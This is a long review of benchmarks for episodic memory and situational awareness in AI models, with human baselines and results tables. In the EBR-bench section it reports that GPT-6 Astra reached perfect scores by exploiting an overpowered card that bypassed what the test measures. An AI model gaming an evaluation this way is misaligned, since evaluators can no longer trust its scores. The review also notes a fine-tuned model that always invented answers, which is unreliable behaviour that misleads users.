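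To find out whether any head stored the position of a passage, the researchers gave the models a list of 60,000 random English nouns, which has an order but no story. For each head, they looked for a weighted sum that reduced each passage's list of numbers to one number, and checked whether sorting the passages by that number put them in the right order. They then applied the same weights to the shuffled novels and a transcript of the British House of Commons to check that the result was not specific to random nouns.

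In each model, one head stood out because its number reflected a passage's position both when the model first read the passage and when it appeared again in the question. Pink and colleagues call this reinstating a time code, although "time" here means position in the text.

To test whether the models use the number that reflects position, the researchers removed it from the head's output only while the model was processing the two passages in the question. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% in both models, leaving them close to chance. Strengthening the number raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%. These interventions are the best evidence that the models rely on the time code.

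Language models normally have a built-in signal for the position of each word. When the researchers switched off this signal in the smaller model, the time code was still there and was even clearer, which is evidence that the code is not simply a copy of the signal. An untrained version of the model had very little of the time code, which suggests that the model learns it in training.

The researchers found a similar head in two other models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using much shorter texts. Removing its contribution lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral-7B and from 65% to 60% in Qwen2.5-7B. In another small experiment, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to put four passages in order instead of two. Removing the time code hurt performance much more in a 25,000-word text than in a 500-word one, so the model may have other ways of keeping track of order in short texts.

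The time code may also explain why the modified model mentioned earlier, which fetches selected episodes, could not put passages from a novel in order. It performed at chance even when it had fetched the right episodes. Pink, Saxena and Toneva think the stored episodes probably contained no information about when they happened. A system can therefore retrieve what happened without being able to determine when, which is a good reason to test order separately from content.

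Researchers don't yet know whether people do anything similar. Pink and colleagues propose comparing the model's time code with the brain's time cells, which fire at particular points in a sequence of events. That comparison would need recordings from human brains, which their experiment did not include.

### Invented books with known events

The order task tests only one of the criteria for episodic memory set out earlier. The benchmark by Huet and colleagues tests more of them, because its questions cover who did what, where and when. They based it on invented books to avoid contamination and to know exactly which events each book contains.

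A program creates each event by drawing one item from each of four lists, which contain 100 dates, 100 places, 100 people and 100 kinds of event. A language model then writes a chapter about the event. The program draws some items much more often than others, so one character might appear in a dozen chapters and another in only one. Automatic checks confirm that each chapter includes its date, place, person and event. The short book has 20 chapters and the long one has 200, or about 100,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process).

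Each question gives some of an event's four tags as a cue and asks for others. It might name a place and ask who was there, or name a person and a place and ask for all the dates. Other questions ask where a character was last seen, or for all of a character's appearances in order. Some ask about people or combinations that are not in the book, so the right response is that there is nothing to report.

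Many questions have several correct answers, so the benchmark needs a score that gives partial credit. Suppose the question is where Ezra Edwards has been, and the book puts him in four places. The model lists three, two of which are correct. Precision is the proportion of the model's answers that are correct, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Recall is the proportion of the true answers that the model found, here 2 out of 4, or 0.50. The F1 score combines them:

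F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 ÷ (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A model that listed every place in the book would have perfect recall but poor precision, and a model that named only one of several correct places would have perfect precision but poor recall.

The original results are mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2024. With the long book in its context window, GPT-4o scored 0.81 on simple recall questions with one matching event, but only 0.53 on those with six or more. Models also had difficulty listing a character's appearances in order. No model gave a complete and correct set of appearances more than 18% of the time, even when order was ignored.

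Two of the results still show how a model can look impressive if we see its score on only one type of question. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.97 on questions with no matching event, better than any other model, but 0.05 on questions with exactly one. It seems to have answered almost every question by saying that there was nothing to report. Huet and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in a version of GPT-4o-mini that they had trained further on questions and answers about single events. It scored 0.83 on single-event questions, which it had already seen in training, and 0.00 on questions with no matching event, because it always made up an answer.

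Researchers have since used the books to compare memory systems. In *Beyond Fact Retrieval*, Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each chapter into structured notes on who was present, in what role, where and when. Their software merges the notes and answers each question using the ones about the people, places or dates in the question. In one chapter, an unnamed man hears Carter Stewart give a talk at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and the text gives the date only when a clock reminds the man of it. The notes link that place and date to Stewart as well, so the system can find them when someone asks where he has spoken.

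GPT-4o scored 0.85 on the long book with these notes and 0.63 with the whole book in its context window. The notes improved precision from 0.77 to 0.87 and recall much more, from 0.62 to 0.89. On questions with six or more matching events, the model found only 23% of the correct answers with the whole book, although 81% of what it listed was right, and found 82% of the correct answers with the notes. The notes also reduced the tokens processed per question from about 101,000 to about 3,600. On a version of the book with 2,000 chapters, the system still scored 0.77.

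*CAST* (2026) also uses the benchmark, testing a memory system organised around characters and scenes on three of the short books. Such results show how much the harness can add, but they give little idea of how well the strongest models of 2026 would do with the plain text. GPT-4o's 0.63 shouldn't be used as an estimate of that either.

The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes events memorable to people. Huet and colleagues acknowledge that their books state dates explicitly, whereas people say "last week" or "after the party". They also generated the chapters independently, so nothing that happens in one causes anything in another. A reader would get no help from the plot, much as with the shuffled novel. But the short book is only about 10,000 tokens long, which most adults could read in under an hour, so a human baseline for it would be quite easy to collect.

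### Memory for what a camera recorded

Readers of a written story can tell which details matter, at least to the author. A video of someone walking through a house shows hundreds of objects that nobody mentions, and a question about any of them may come as a surprise. Questions about such a video are therefore closer than questions about a story to the unexpected questions that researchers use to test memory in animals.

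OpenEQA, a benchmark that researchers at Meta released in 2024, includes a set of "episodic memory" questions. A model receives a recording of a walk through a building and answers questions about it, such as where an object was. People scored above 80 out of 100, and GPT-4V, the strongest model in the original comparison, scored about 50. GPT-4V is several generations old, so this gap does not describe current models.

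A more recent benchmark, *EMemBench* (2026), tests models on their memory of games. People answered the same questions twice, first from memory and then with access to the record that the models use. On visual games, they scored 15.8% from memory and 59.2% with the record. So a human baseline for video can be much higher if people are allowed to look again, and we need to know which kind of baseline was used before we conclude that a model remembers a video better or worse than a person.

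The order task could also work with video, since Pink and colleagues designed it for any kind of sequence. A researcher could show two short clips from the video and ask which came first. The answer key would be exact, and unlike readers of a novel, the viewers could all watch at the same speed and wait the same length of time before the test.

### Remembering or looking it up

People taking a reading comprehension test can usually look back at the text. By that standard, most of the model scores above measure reading comprehension, because the model had all or part of the book in its context window when it answered. The tests on invented books are the most like an ordinary comprehension test, because every answer is in the text and a patient person with a searchable copy could find nearly all of them.

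The order task is less like ordinary comprehension, because the passages don't state their own positions. But a person allowed to look through the novel would find both passages and score close to 100%. The Llama models had the whole novel available and still got many pairs wrong, so they could not make full use of it. Readers got similar scores, but their errors came from having forgotten most of the book.

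A test of memory has to remove the text before asking the questions. Of the results for books, only those for models trained further on the text fully meet this condition. In the order task, those models did no better than before that training, and on the invented books, the model had learned particular answers but could not combine them. An external memory store partly meets the condition because it removes the full text but then retrieves pieces of it. The score therefore depends on whether it retrieves the right pieces and whether they keep their place in the story.

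The alternative is to leave the text in the model's context window and let people consult it too. *EMemBench* reports human baselines both with and without access to the record. The difference is also large on its main set of questions, where people scored 23.2% from memory and 65.6% with the record. A model should be compared with the second figure if the record is in its context window, and with the first if it no longer is.

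The available human scores are much more limited for books. The order task has human scores only for answers given from memory, and only for one novel. The people tested were keen readers who belonged to a website about reading. The published comparisons on the invented books include models and memory systems but no people. A human baseline would help most on those books, because they test whether someone can keep track of who did what, where and when. A volunteer could read the short one in less than an hour.

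## Tests of a system's memory of its own past

Questions about a system's own past, and the answer key, can't be written until the events are over, because the system's actions partly determine what there is to remember. For example, an assistant that spent a month helping someone renovate a kitchen might have prevented a delivery problem in the third week by recommending different tiles in the first. No other system shares that past, whereas every reader of a novel can be given the same questions.

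A system that remembers its own actions can also confuse what it tried to do with what it did, a mistake that readers rarely make. *EMemBench* tests models on games they have just played. When asked how often they had collected wood, some models counted every attempt to chop it.

### Questions from the player's own game

Games suit this kind of test because the software can log everything that happens. *EMemBench* uses 15 text adventures, in which the model reads descriptions and chooses actions, and Crafter, a survival game in which the model sees images. The model plays for up to 200 steps while the software logs what it saw and did, along with facts it may not have seen, such as its exact position on the map.

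Short programs called templates then turn the log into questions. One template produces questions about what the player did a certain number of steps before some event. If the log shows that the player first slept at step 90, the template can produce a question about what the player did four steps earlier and store the action logged at step 86 as the correct answer. Nobody has to write or check the questions. Each game yields about 80 of them, with at most two from any template so that no single type dominates. The model that played the game then answers, using only what it could observe and whatever memory system it has.

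The questions cover seven skills. The examples in the table are from Crafter, and the scores, in percent, are from the text adventures. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the record of its game in its context window. Eleven people also played the text adventures, for about 40 minutes a game, and answered questions about their own games.

| Skill | Example | GPT-5.1 with the record | People with the record | People from memory |
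|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | How many wooden swords did you have at step 120? | 76.7 | 80.6 | 14.1 |
| Linked facts | What did you do four steps before you first slept? | 35.7 | 59.4 | 9.8 |
| Induction | What was your longest unbroken run of upward moves? | 30.7 | 53.9 | 19.9 |
| Spatial | In which direction was the nearest lake at step 103? | 34.5 | 54.9 | 16.5 |
| Temporal | Did you run low on food before you first collected wood? | 54.1 | 76.0 | 49.1 |
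| Logical | What caused your death? | 57.6 | 47.4 | 24.2 |
| False premise | When did you first collect a diamond? (You never did.) | 46.9 | 74.3 | 41.8 |
| All questions | | 49.7 | 65.6 | 23.2 |

With the same kind of record, people beat GPT-5.1 on everything except the logical questions. The real gap may be wider, because people had only 60 seconds per question. When the researchers allowed 180 seconds, people's score with the record rose from 65.6% to 71.6%. Some people also seem to have played longer games, since one of their questions was about step 334, and the models tended to do worse on longer games. But GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, and a newer one might do much better.

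The scores people achieved from memory are a poor guide to human episodic memory. The researchers acknowledge that some questions, such as those about exact counts at a given step, are beyond ordinary memory by design. People playing an adventure game don't normally try to remember how many swords they had at step 120. The relatively high score on temporal questions may also partly reflect guessing, because some of those questions have only two possible answers.

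*EMemBench* also compares three memory systems with the simple method of putting the record in the context window. Mem0 extracts and stores what seems important, LangMem provides tools for saving and updating long-term memories, and A-MEM keeps a network of linked notes. The table gives their overall percentage accuracy on the text adventures with GPT-5.1 and two smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

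| Memory design | GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in the context window | 49.7 | 40.8 | 44.9 |
| Mem0 | 36.3 | 35.2 | 41.4 |
| LangMem | 48.8 | 49.0 | 42.2 |
| A-MEM | 49.9 | 51.4 | 51.9 |

A-MEM raised the Qwen models' scores by 7 to 11 points and had no measurable effect on GPT-5.1's, so a good memory system seems to matter more for a model that handles a long record badly. With A-MEM, all three models scored about the same. A-MEM was the only system tested on Crafter, because the other two memory systems can't store images, and it changed the scores by less than three points in either direction.

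With Mem0, GPT-5.1 got 92% of the false-premise questions right but only 9% of the questions about linked facts, a trade-off that isn't visible in the overall scores. A system whose notes leave out most of the details would often reply that a question has no answer, which is the correct reply to a false-premise question, such as one about diamonds the player never found.

To test whether it matters that the past is the system's own, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, play each text adventure once, then asked the systems built on GPT-5.1 about those games. GPT-5.1 did better on GPT-4.1's games than on its own when the record was in its context window, but better on its own games when it used LangMem or A-MEM. The researchers conclude that questions about a supplied history and questions about a lived one test different things. That may be right for systems that take notes as they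 play, but having played the game gave GPT-5.1 no visible advantage when it had the whole record in context.

They also compare their results with those on LoCoMo, a set of long invented conversations often used to test memory systems. On LoCoMo, memory systems improved answers to temporal questions by 17 to 35 points, whereas in the games they lowered Qwen3-32B's temporal score by 7 to 14 points. But this contrast depends on the model, since LangMem raised GPT-5.1's temporal score in the games from 54% to 70%.

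### What a better record adds

If scores differ this much between memory systems using the same model, a better memory system might raise them without any change to the model's weights. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for this purpose. The paper distinguishes episodic recollection, which is reconstructing an event with its time, place and participants, from episodic reasoning, which is working something out from several events, such as their order or number.

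Their system first turns each conversation into two kinds of entry. Suppose that on 14 May the kitchen client, Marta, tells the assistant that she cancelled the oak worktop yesterday. A language model writes a short summary, which Shu and colleagues call a gist, and converts "yesterday" into a date: "On 13 May, Marta cancelled the oak worktop." It also extracts a fact in three parts (Marta, cancelled, oak worktop) and attaches the date. The system links the gist to "Marta" and "oak worktop", and to other gists with a similar meaning, so the entries form a graph. New entries don't overwrite old ones, even when they conflict. If Marta changes her mind again in June, the system can still retrieve the May plan.

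To answer a question, the model searches the graph by meaning or keyword. It can then follow links from what it finds, restrict the results to a range of dates, and search again until it has enough information.

Shu and colleagues tested recollection on LoCoMo and on REALTALK, a set of real conversations between people. They tested reasoning on Complex-TR and Test of Time, two sets of questions about dated facts. The table compares REMem (the better of its two versions on each test) with HippoRAG 2, an earlier memory system, and with a model given the whole text in its context window. Answers on Test of Time had to match the correct answer exactly, and a language model graded the answers on the other three tests.

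| Test | Capacity | Whole text | HippoRAG 2 | REMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | recollection | 76.7 | 74.0 | 77.5 |
| REALTALK | recollection | 65.1 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| Complex-TR | reasoning | 81.6 | 81.5 | 89.6 |
| Test of Time | reasoning | 79.7 | 66.9 | 93.1 |

On recollection, REMem did no better than giving the model the whole text, allowing for the margin of error. Its advantage there is practical, since a month of conversations may not fit in the context window. Better retrieval would not help much on LoCoMo, because a model given exactly the messages it needed scored 81.0%, only 3.5 points above REMem. Most of the remaining errors must come from how the model uses the messages, or from the questions and the grading.

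REMem scored 8 points higher than a model given the whole text on one reasoning test and 13 points higher on the other. These gains come from the harness. One of REMem's search tools can sort entries by date and count them, so the software may be doing some of what is scored as reasoning. If so, the fair human comparison is someone with a searchable database of the same events, rather than someone with transcripts.

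None of the four tests concerns REMem's own past, because the researchers supplied all the conversations and facts. The scores measure how well it organises a record, which an assistant would also need to do with its own history, but they don't measure whether an assistant would record the right things during a kitchen task.

### Learning from earlier attempts

Besides asking a system about its past, evaluators can test its memory by checking whether experience changes what it does next, which comes under the criterion of flexible use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, does this with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play the opening segment of *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game where the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch chose the game because it is too obscure for models to have learned much about it in training, and because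 it depends more on planning and tactics than on vision. The segment has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that models' scores stayed roughly flat over repeated games. In the original version, a model played 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth of its games counted. The model had the rules, a database of cards and a map, and Epoch encouraged it to take notes. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but only because they started higher. An experienced human player had achieved about 20 of the 21 objectives, far more than any model.

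The models kept making the basic mistake of losing too many cards to fatigue. Obstacles and hostile creatures cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a player who acts at random loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight. They also tried few different decks, although they could have experimented in the games that didn't count. With a guide written by an experienced player, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were not the only problem.

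The July result is out of date. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best one. The human scores come from a study in July and August 2026, for which Epoch recruited 15 people from its staff's personal and professional networks. Some already knew the game, and two dropped out. Epoch paid participants $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

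A model can score high without learning from experience if it plays well from the start. Epoch therefore compares a model's best score in the last two of ten games with its best score when it gets only two games. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. So some models can now learn at least a little from their earlier games.

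It is hard to say whether people learn more than models. Nobody can make a person forget eight games and start afresh, so Epoch subtracts people's best score in their first two games from their best in their last two. That may exaggerate human learning, because people knew their early games didn't count. Epoch read records of their play and found that they tried hard from the beginning, which reduces this problem, but the human and model measures still differ.

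The human baseline also includes games played with a card that is now banned. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists one researcher's reports, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting this one overpowered card. The card lets a player bypass much of the fatigue and travel that the benchmark is supposed to test, so Epoch banned it in September. But the best human player had used it too. Astra and later models are now scored without the card, while the human scores they are compared with come from games in which it was legal. This comparison favours the humans, and only a new human study without the card would correct it.

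EBR-bench tests the harness along with the model. When the context window fills to a set limit, which happens several times in each game, the harness replaces the window's contents with a summary. The model then has only the summary and its notes as a record of earlier events. Changing only this limit had a large effect on scores. With a limit of 250,000 tokens instead of a much larger one, GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower.

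An audit that Epoch commissioned from Generality Labs found that models left contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. This is a fair criticism if the goal is to win the game, but an anecdote about one occasion is closer to episodic memory than a rule such as "deal with the wolves first". A player could do very well on EBR-bench by writing down good rules and forgetting every game it learned them from. The benchmark therefore measures how well a system turns episodes into general knowledge. This requires some memory of each episode, but perhaps only until the player has drawn the lesson.

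### A score of zero for long-term storage

Some researchers would not count notes as memory. *A Definition of AGI* includes long-term memory storage, the ability to acquire and keep new information from recent experience, as one of its ten components. It is worth 10 of the 100 points, with 4 for linking unrelated pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. The gist category includes a test of episodic memory, with the example question "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?" GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero in all three categories.

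*A Definition of AGI* treats long context windows and retrieval from external stores as "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. The paper argues that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Retrieval would probably let an assistant answer a question about yesterday's conversation, but the paper argues that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for an integrated memory of what the system has been through. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises the paper's scoring scheme for weighting every component equally, but agrees on this point and says such models use context windows and retrieval "to fake persistence".

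The practical complaints are good reasons to test systems over weeks instead of minutes, but weaker reasons for a score of zero, because a store that fails after three weeks may still have kept information for three days. *A Definition of AGI* also suggests that a real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. If an added module can count as memory, there must be a reason to exclude an added store of text, and the best candidate is a difference in what the system can do. One of the paper's own tests looks for such a difference by checking whether a system applies a user's preferences consistently over time without a reminder. An assistant that searches its log only when someone asks about the past would fail that test.

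In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no newer system had an official score. The paper invites anyone to grade a system, but two graders who disagreed about whether a log counts as memory could give the same assistant very different scores.

### The same assistant with and without a log

Suppose that in the second month of the renovation, Marta asks the assistant which worktop it recommended first and why she rejected it. If the assistant starts every session with an empty context window, it can't answer, but the same model with a searchable log of past sessions finds that it recommended oak and that Marta was worried about water stains. Her architect, who was at every meeting, remembers the oak but has to look up the reason in his notebook.

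The version without a log fails however good the model is, so comparing it with the architect would tell us nothing new. We could instead compare the version with a log to the architect without his notebook. In *EMemBench*, GPT-5.1 with its record scored about twice as high as people did from memory. This comparison is useful if Marta wants to know whom to ask about a detail, but it doesn't show that the assistant's memory is twice as good as the architect's, since only the assistant has a transcript.

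The assistant with its log is the right system to compare with a person, because Marta uses the two together, and DeepMind's rule about testing whole systems supports this choice. The architect should then have the same kind of record. If the log is a full transcript, he should get the transcript too, and the comparison measures who is better at finding and using what it contains. People did better on that comparison in *EMemBench*.

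If the assistant writes its own notes, the architect should too, during the meetings and within a similar limit on length. Deciding what to write down is part of the task, and someone who gets a perfect transcript afterwards never has to do it. *EMemBench* has no scores for people who took their own notes, because its participants had either the record or nothing, so the results for A-MEM have no matching human baseline. EBR-bench comes closer, since Epoch tried to give people and models the same conditions, but Epoch's description of the human study gives no rule about notes.

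Testing the architect without his notebook would still be worthwhile, because the difference between his two scores shows how much the notes contribute. The assistant needs a different control. A tester could replace its log with one from another assistant that worked on a different kitchen, changing only the client's name. The assistant would probably describe those sessions as its own, because the log is its only evidence of what it did. An architect who opened a colleague's notebook by mistake would soon notice that he had not been at those meetings.

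## Situational awareness as a grasp of one's surroundings

Situational awareness in the older sense means noticing what is around you and understanding what it means, often quickly. A motorway driver has only a few seconds to do this when a van appears beside her, whereas someone recalling a meeting can usually take her time. This sense of the term doesn't cover what a model knows about itself. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and largely from research on aviation accidents.

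### Endsley's three levels

Most later tests start from the model Endsley presented in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises her definition of situational awareness as perceiving the elements of one's environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they are likely to do next.

Suppose brake lights come on three cars ahead of the driver. At the first level, she perceives the lights, her own speed and the van in the next lane. At the second, she combines these to understand that traffic is stopping and the van is blocking her way out. At the third, she projects that the gap in front of her will close in about four seconds unless she brakes.

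An error at one level usually leads to an error at the next. If a driver hasn't checked her mirror, she may think the next lane is free and wrongly predict that she can swerve into it. But she can see everything correctly and still fail to understand what it means, as learner drivers often do. A test therefore needs questions at each level to find out where her awareness failed.

Endsley treats attention and working memory as the main limits on awareness. The driver can't watch the mirror and the brake lights at once, so part of her skill is knowing where to look next.

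Whether a driver crashes is a poor measure of her awareness, because she might understand the situation perfectly and brake too late, or have no idea what is going on and avoid a crash by luck. Researchers who want to measure awareness separately from driving have to find out what she knows.

### Freezing the simulation

Endsley's method for doing so is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. With a driver, it works like this:

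1. Researchers list what a driver needs to know at each of the three levels.
2. The driver takes a trip in a simulator.
3. At a random moment, the researchers freeze the simulation and blank the screens.
4. They ask about that moment. Which lane is the van in? Is there room to change lanes? Which car will brake next?
5. They check her answers against the simulator's record, and the trip continues.

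The random timing prevents the driver from preparing for the questions. Freezing the trip also means the driver doesn't have to answer afterwards. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* explains that people who are asked later forget, reconstruct what must have happened and generalise too much.

Drivers' ratings of their own awareness are much easier to collect, but a driver who never saw the van doesn't know she missed it and may give herself full marks. Ratings at the end of a trip also tend to reflect how well the trip went. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon and colleagues compared a freeze method with self-ratings and interviews on a planning task. Only the freeze scores correlated significantly with how well people did the task. Scores from the three methods didn't correlate significantly with one another, so the methods were probably measuring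 different things, although all three were meant to measure situational awareness.

SAGAT's interruptions might change how people behave for the rest of the trip. The test might also measure memory instead of awareness, because the driver has to answer from memory once the screens are blank. Endsley examined both problems in two studies, also published in 1995, and found that the freezes did not disturb normal behaviour and that the limits of memory did not distort the results. Critics still object that a freeze captures only what people can recall and put into words. A driver may respond to a van at the edge of her vision without being able to report it. Some researchers have proposed tracking eye movements instead.

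Freezes are also impossible on a real road or in a real cockpit, a limitation that Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, which Endsley co-wrote. They examined whether two brain measurements, electrical activity at the scalp and a light-based measure of blood oxygen, could track awareness without interruption.

### Situations in writing

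*Towards Benchmarking Situational Awareness of Large Language Models* (Tang, Chu and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt to apply all three levels to language models. It introduced SA-Bench, a text-based benchmark with tasks on perceiving an environment, comprehending a situation and projecting its future. Even the best of the models tested, which included GPT-4, LLaMA3 and Qwen1.5, performed well below people. Those models are several generations old, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

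Text is a poor way to test the first level, perception. A writer who mentions "a van in the next lane" has already noticed the van and decided that it matters, which is much of what a driver has to do for herself. The reader only has to understand the sentence. Text is better for testing comprehension and projection, because a reader can still fail to realize that the van blocks the way out.

### Walking around with a camera

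Tests that use video require the model to pick out more of the relevant details itself. In *SAW-Bench*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) test what they call situated awareness, the ability to relate oneself to one's physical surroundings and work out what one could do there. They cite Endsley's theory, but most of their questions are about the position and movement of the person whose viewpoint the video shows.

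People wearing smart glasses recorded 786 silent videos in places such as lecture halls, courtyards and car parks. In most videos, they followed planned routes, so the researchers knew in advance where each wearer would go. The benchmark has 2,071 multiple-choice questions in six tasks. The table shows the percentage accuracy of random guessing, people and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 23 models tested.

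| Task | Example of what it asks | Guessing | People | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-localisation | Are you near the corner, side or centre of the room? | 34.0 | 94.0 | 48.5 |
| Relative direction | Seen from where you started, where did you end up? | 25.9 | 89.4 | 41.1 |
| Route shape | Did you walk in a straight line, a zigzag or a circle? | 21.4 | 97.6 | 64.8 |
| Reverse route plan | How do you get back to where you started? | 27.5 | 93.0 | 61.6 |
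| Spatial memory | What has changed in the room? | 28.0 | 88.5 | 66.0 |
| Spatial affordance | Is this action physically possible from here? | 56.2 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| All questions | | 27.5 | 91.6 | 53.9 |

The overall scores of 91.55% and 53.89% differ by 37.66 percentage points. The abstract of *Learning Situated Awareness in the Real World* on the conference's website gives a gap of 31.97 points for the same videos and the same best model, and doesn't explain the difference. The larger figure is better supported because it appears in the copy of the paper with the conference's proceedings notice, and because the average of the six task scores, weighted by the number of questions in each, matches both overall scores.

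The gap between the model and humans looks smallest on affordance, at eight points, but guessing alone gets 56% of those questions right. Humans score only 23 points above guessing on affordance, and the model scores 15 above. On relative direction, the model also scores 15 points above guessing, but humans score 63 above.

Li and colleagues ran two controls to check that the questions could not be answered without the video. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got only the question and the answer options. In the other, it first described the video in at most 200 words and then answered from that description. It scored 31.34% both times, slightly above guessing, compared with 41.04% when it answered from the video itself. So the questions do require the video, though seeing it raised GPT-5.2's score by less than 10 percentage points.

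The second control is weaker evidence that words can't convey this kind of information, because the descriptions were general and not written with the questions in mind. A note such as "walked ahead, turned left, walked on, turned right" would be enough to answer most questions about the route.

Some of the models' errors were consistent. When a wearer walked in a straight line while looking from side to side, Gemini 3 Flash called the route a zigzag 60% of the time because it mistook head turns for changes of course. Its accuracy on relative direction fell from 73% on straight routes to 41% on routes with two turns, while human accuracy fell from 100% to 90%. Models also tended to treat objects that were out of view as absent.

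The human baseline comes from only two graduate students, who had the full videos and no time limit. On spatial memory, one scored 94% and the other 83%. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the students, like the models, watched the videos without having taken the walks. They could not use the sense of balance and movement that normally helps people keep track of where they are.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones may do better.

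### What a scene implies

Newer models have taken a different test, which focuses less on the viewer's position and more on what a scene means. The questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) are about things that a picture or silent video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car could fit between two parked ones, why a man has stopped running after a bus, or what a fish will hit if it keeps swimming in the same direction.

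Writers produced 3,466 such tasks. Reviewers rejected any that could be solved just by looking closely enough at the picture, that needed specialist knowledge, or whose answer they could not agree on. After three rounds, 522 tasks remained, 288 with images and 234 with videos. People and models answer in their own words, and a language model checks each answer against a list of required points. An answer that misses any point counts as wrong.

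People scored 93.1%. The best of the 25 models in the paper, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and only 6.6% when the researchers withheld the pictures and videos. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place with 55.4% on the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which belongs to one of the companies behind the benchmark. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so either model could be the better one, but both are far behind people.

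Twenty people contributed to the human score. They reported being sure of 459 answers and unsure of 63. That makes 522 answers, so each task apparently got one human answer and each person did about 26 tasks. This is enough to give a reasonable average, but it doesn't show how much people differ. The reviewers had also removed the tasks that people disagreed about, which must have raised the human score. In randomly chosen everyday scenes, people would often disagree about who looks bored or who is in charge. Guo and colleagues say that scores on questions about what someone in a scene is thinking or feeling measure agreement with the annotators, not the truth about the people shown.

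The researchers sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, meaning that the model misread something visible, such as which way a person was facing. Another 41% were failures of what they call latent inference, where the model missed something that the scene only implied, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5% were errors in reasoning from correctly understood facts. In Endsley's terms, the perception errors belong to the first level, and most of the latent-inference errors are closer to the second.

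The benchmark also has 51 questions about what will happen next, which come closest to the third level. GPT-6 Astra got 53% of them right. Across all the models, misreading which way something was facing was the most common cause of failure on these questions, accounting for 42% of failures. In one picture, a large fish is pointing down towards the sand, but Astra answered that it would hit a coral-covered rock to the lower left. That prediction would have been sensible if the fish had been facing the rock, so the model, like the driver who hasn't checked her mirror, may have been able to project but started from the wrong facts.

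These percentages are less certain than they look, because a language model assigned the causes using only the question, the correct answer and the wrong answer, without seeing the picture. A tested model that saw the fish correctly but then reasoned incorrectly could have given the same answer and received the same label.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers put some of the models in a harness that let them crop, enlarge and re-examine the pictures, and tested them on 388 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% and GPT-6 Astra's from 54.4% to 59.3%. Cases where a model had missed the decisive clue fell by 29%, as one would expect if it hadn't looked closely enough the first time. Errors about depth, where a model assumed that two things overlapping in a flat picture were lined up in space, hardly fell, since enlarging a picture adds no information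 about depth. But Claude Opus 5 also did many times as much reasoning in its harness, which may account for some of its improvement.

### Situations that keep changing

In both visual benchmarks, the recording ends before the first question, so the model cannot affect the events in it, and the situation does not get worse while the model thinks. Endsley's theory, by contrast, is about people operating systthat keep changing, partly because of what those people do. For example, a pilot who lowers the landing gear slows the aircraft, so she has to update her estimate of where it will be in a minute.

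Whoever makes a recording also chooses where to look. The people wearing the smart glasses chose when to turn their heads, and the model received whatever they saw. A driver makes that choice every second, and each glance at the mirror takes her eyes off the road. The tools in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* give the model some of this choice by letting it decide which part of a picture to enlarge. But the recording is fixed, so the model can enlarge every part in turn. In one case, Claude Opus 5 took 121 steps to work out from a 30-second clip which rugby team had won.

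Time matters most for projection, since a correct prediction is useless once the event has happened. GPT-6 Astra used an average of about 2,900 tokens of reasoning on each task. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, that would take 29 seconds, but the driver's gap closes in four. Reasoning less would save time but lower accuracy. Astra's scores on the benchmark's four groups of tasks rose by about 8 to 16 points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. We can't say how people would compare under a deadline, because the human results cover accuracy and confidence but not speed.

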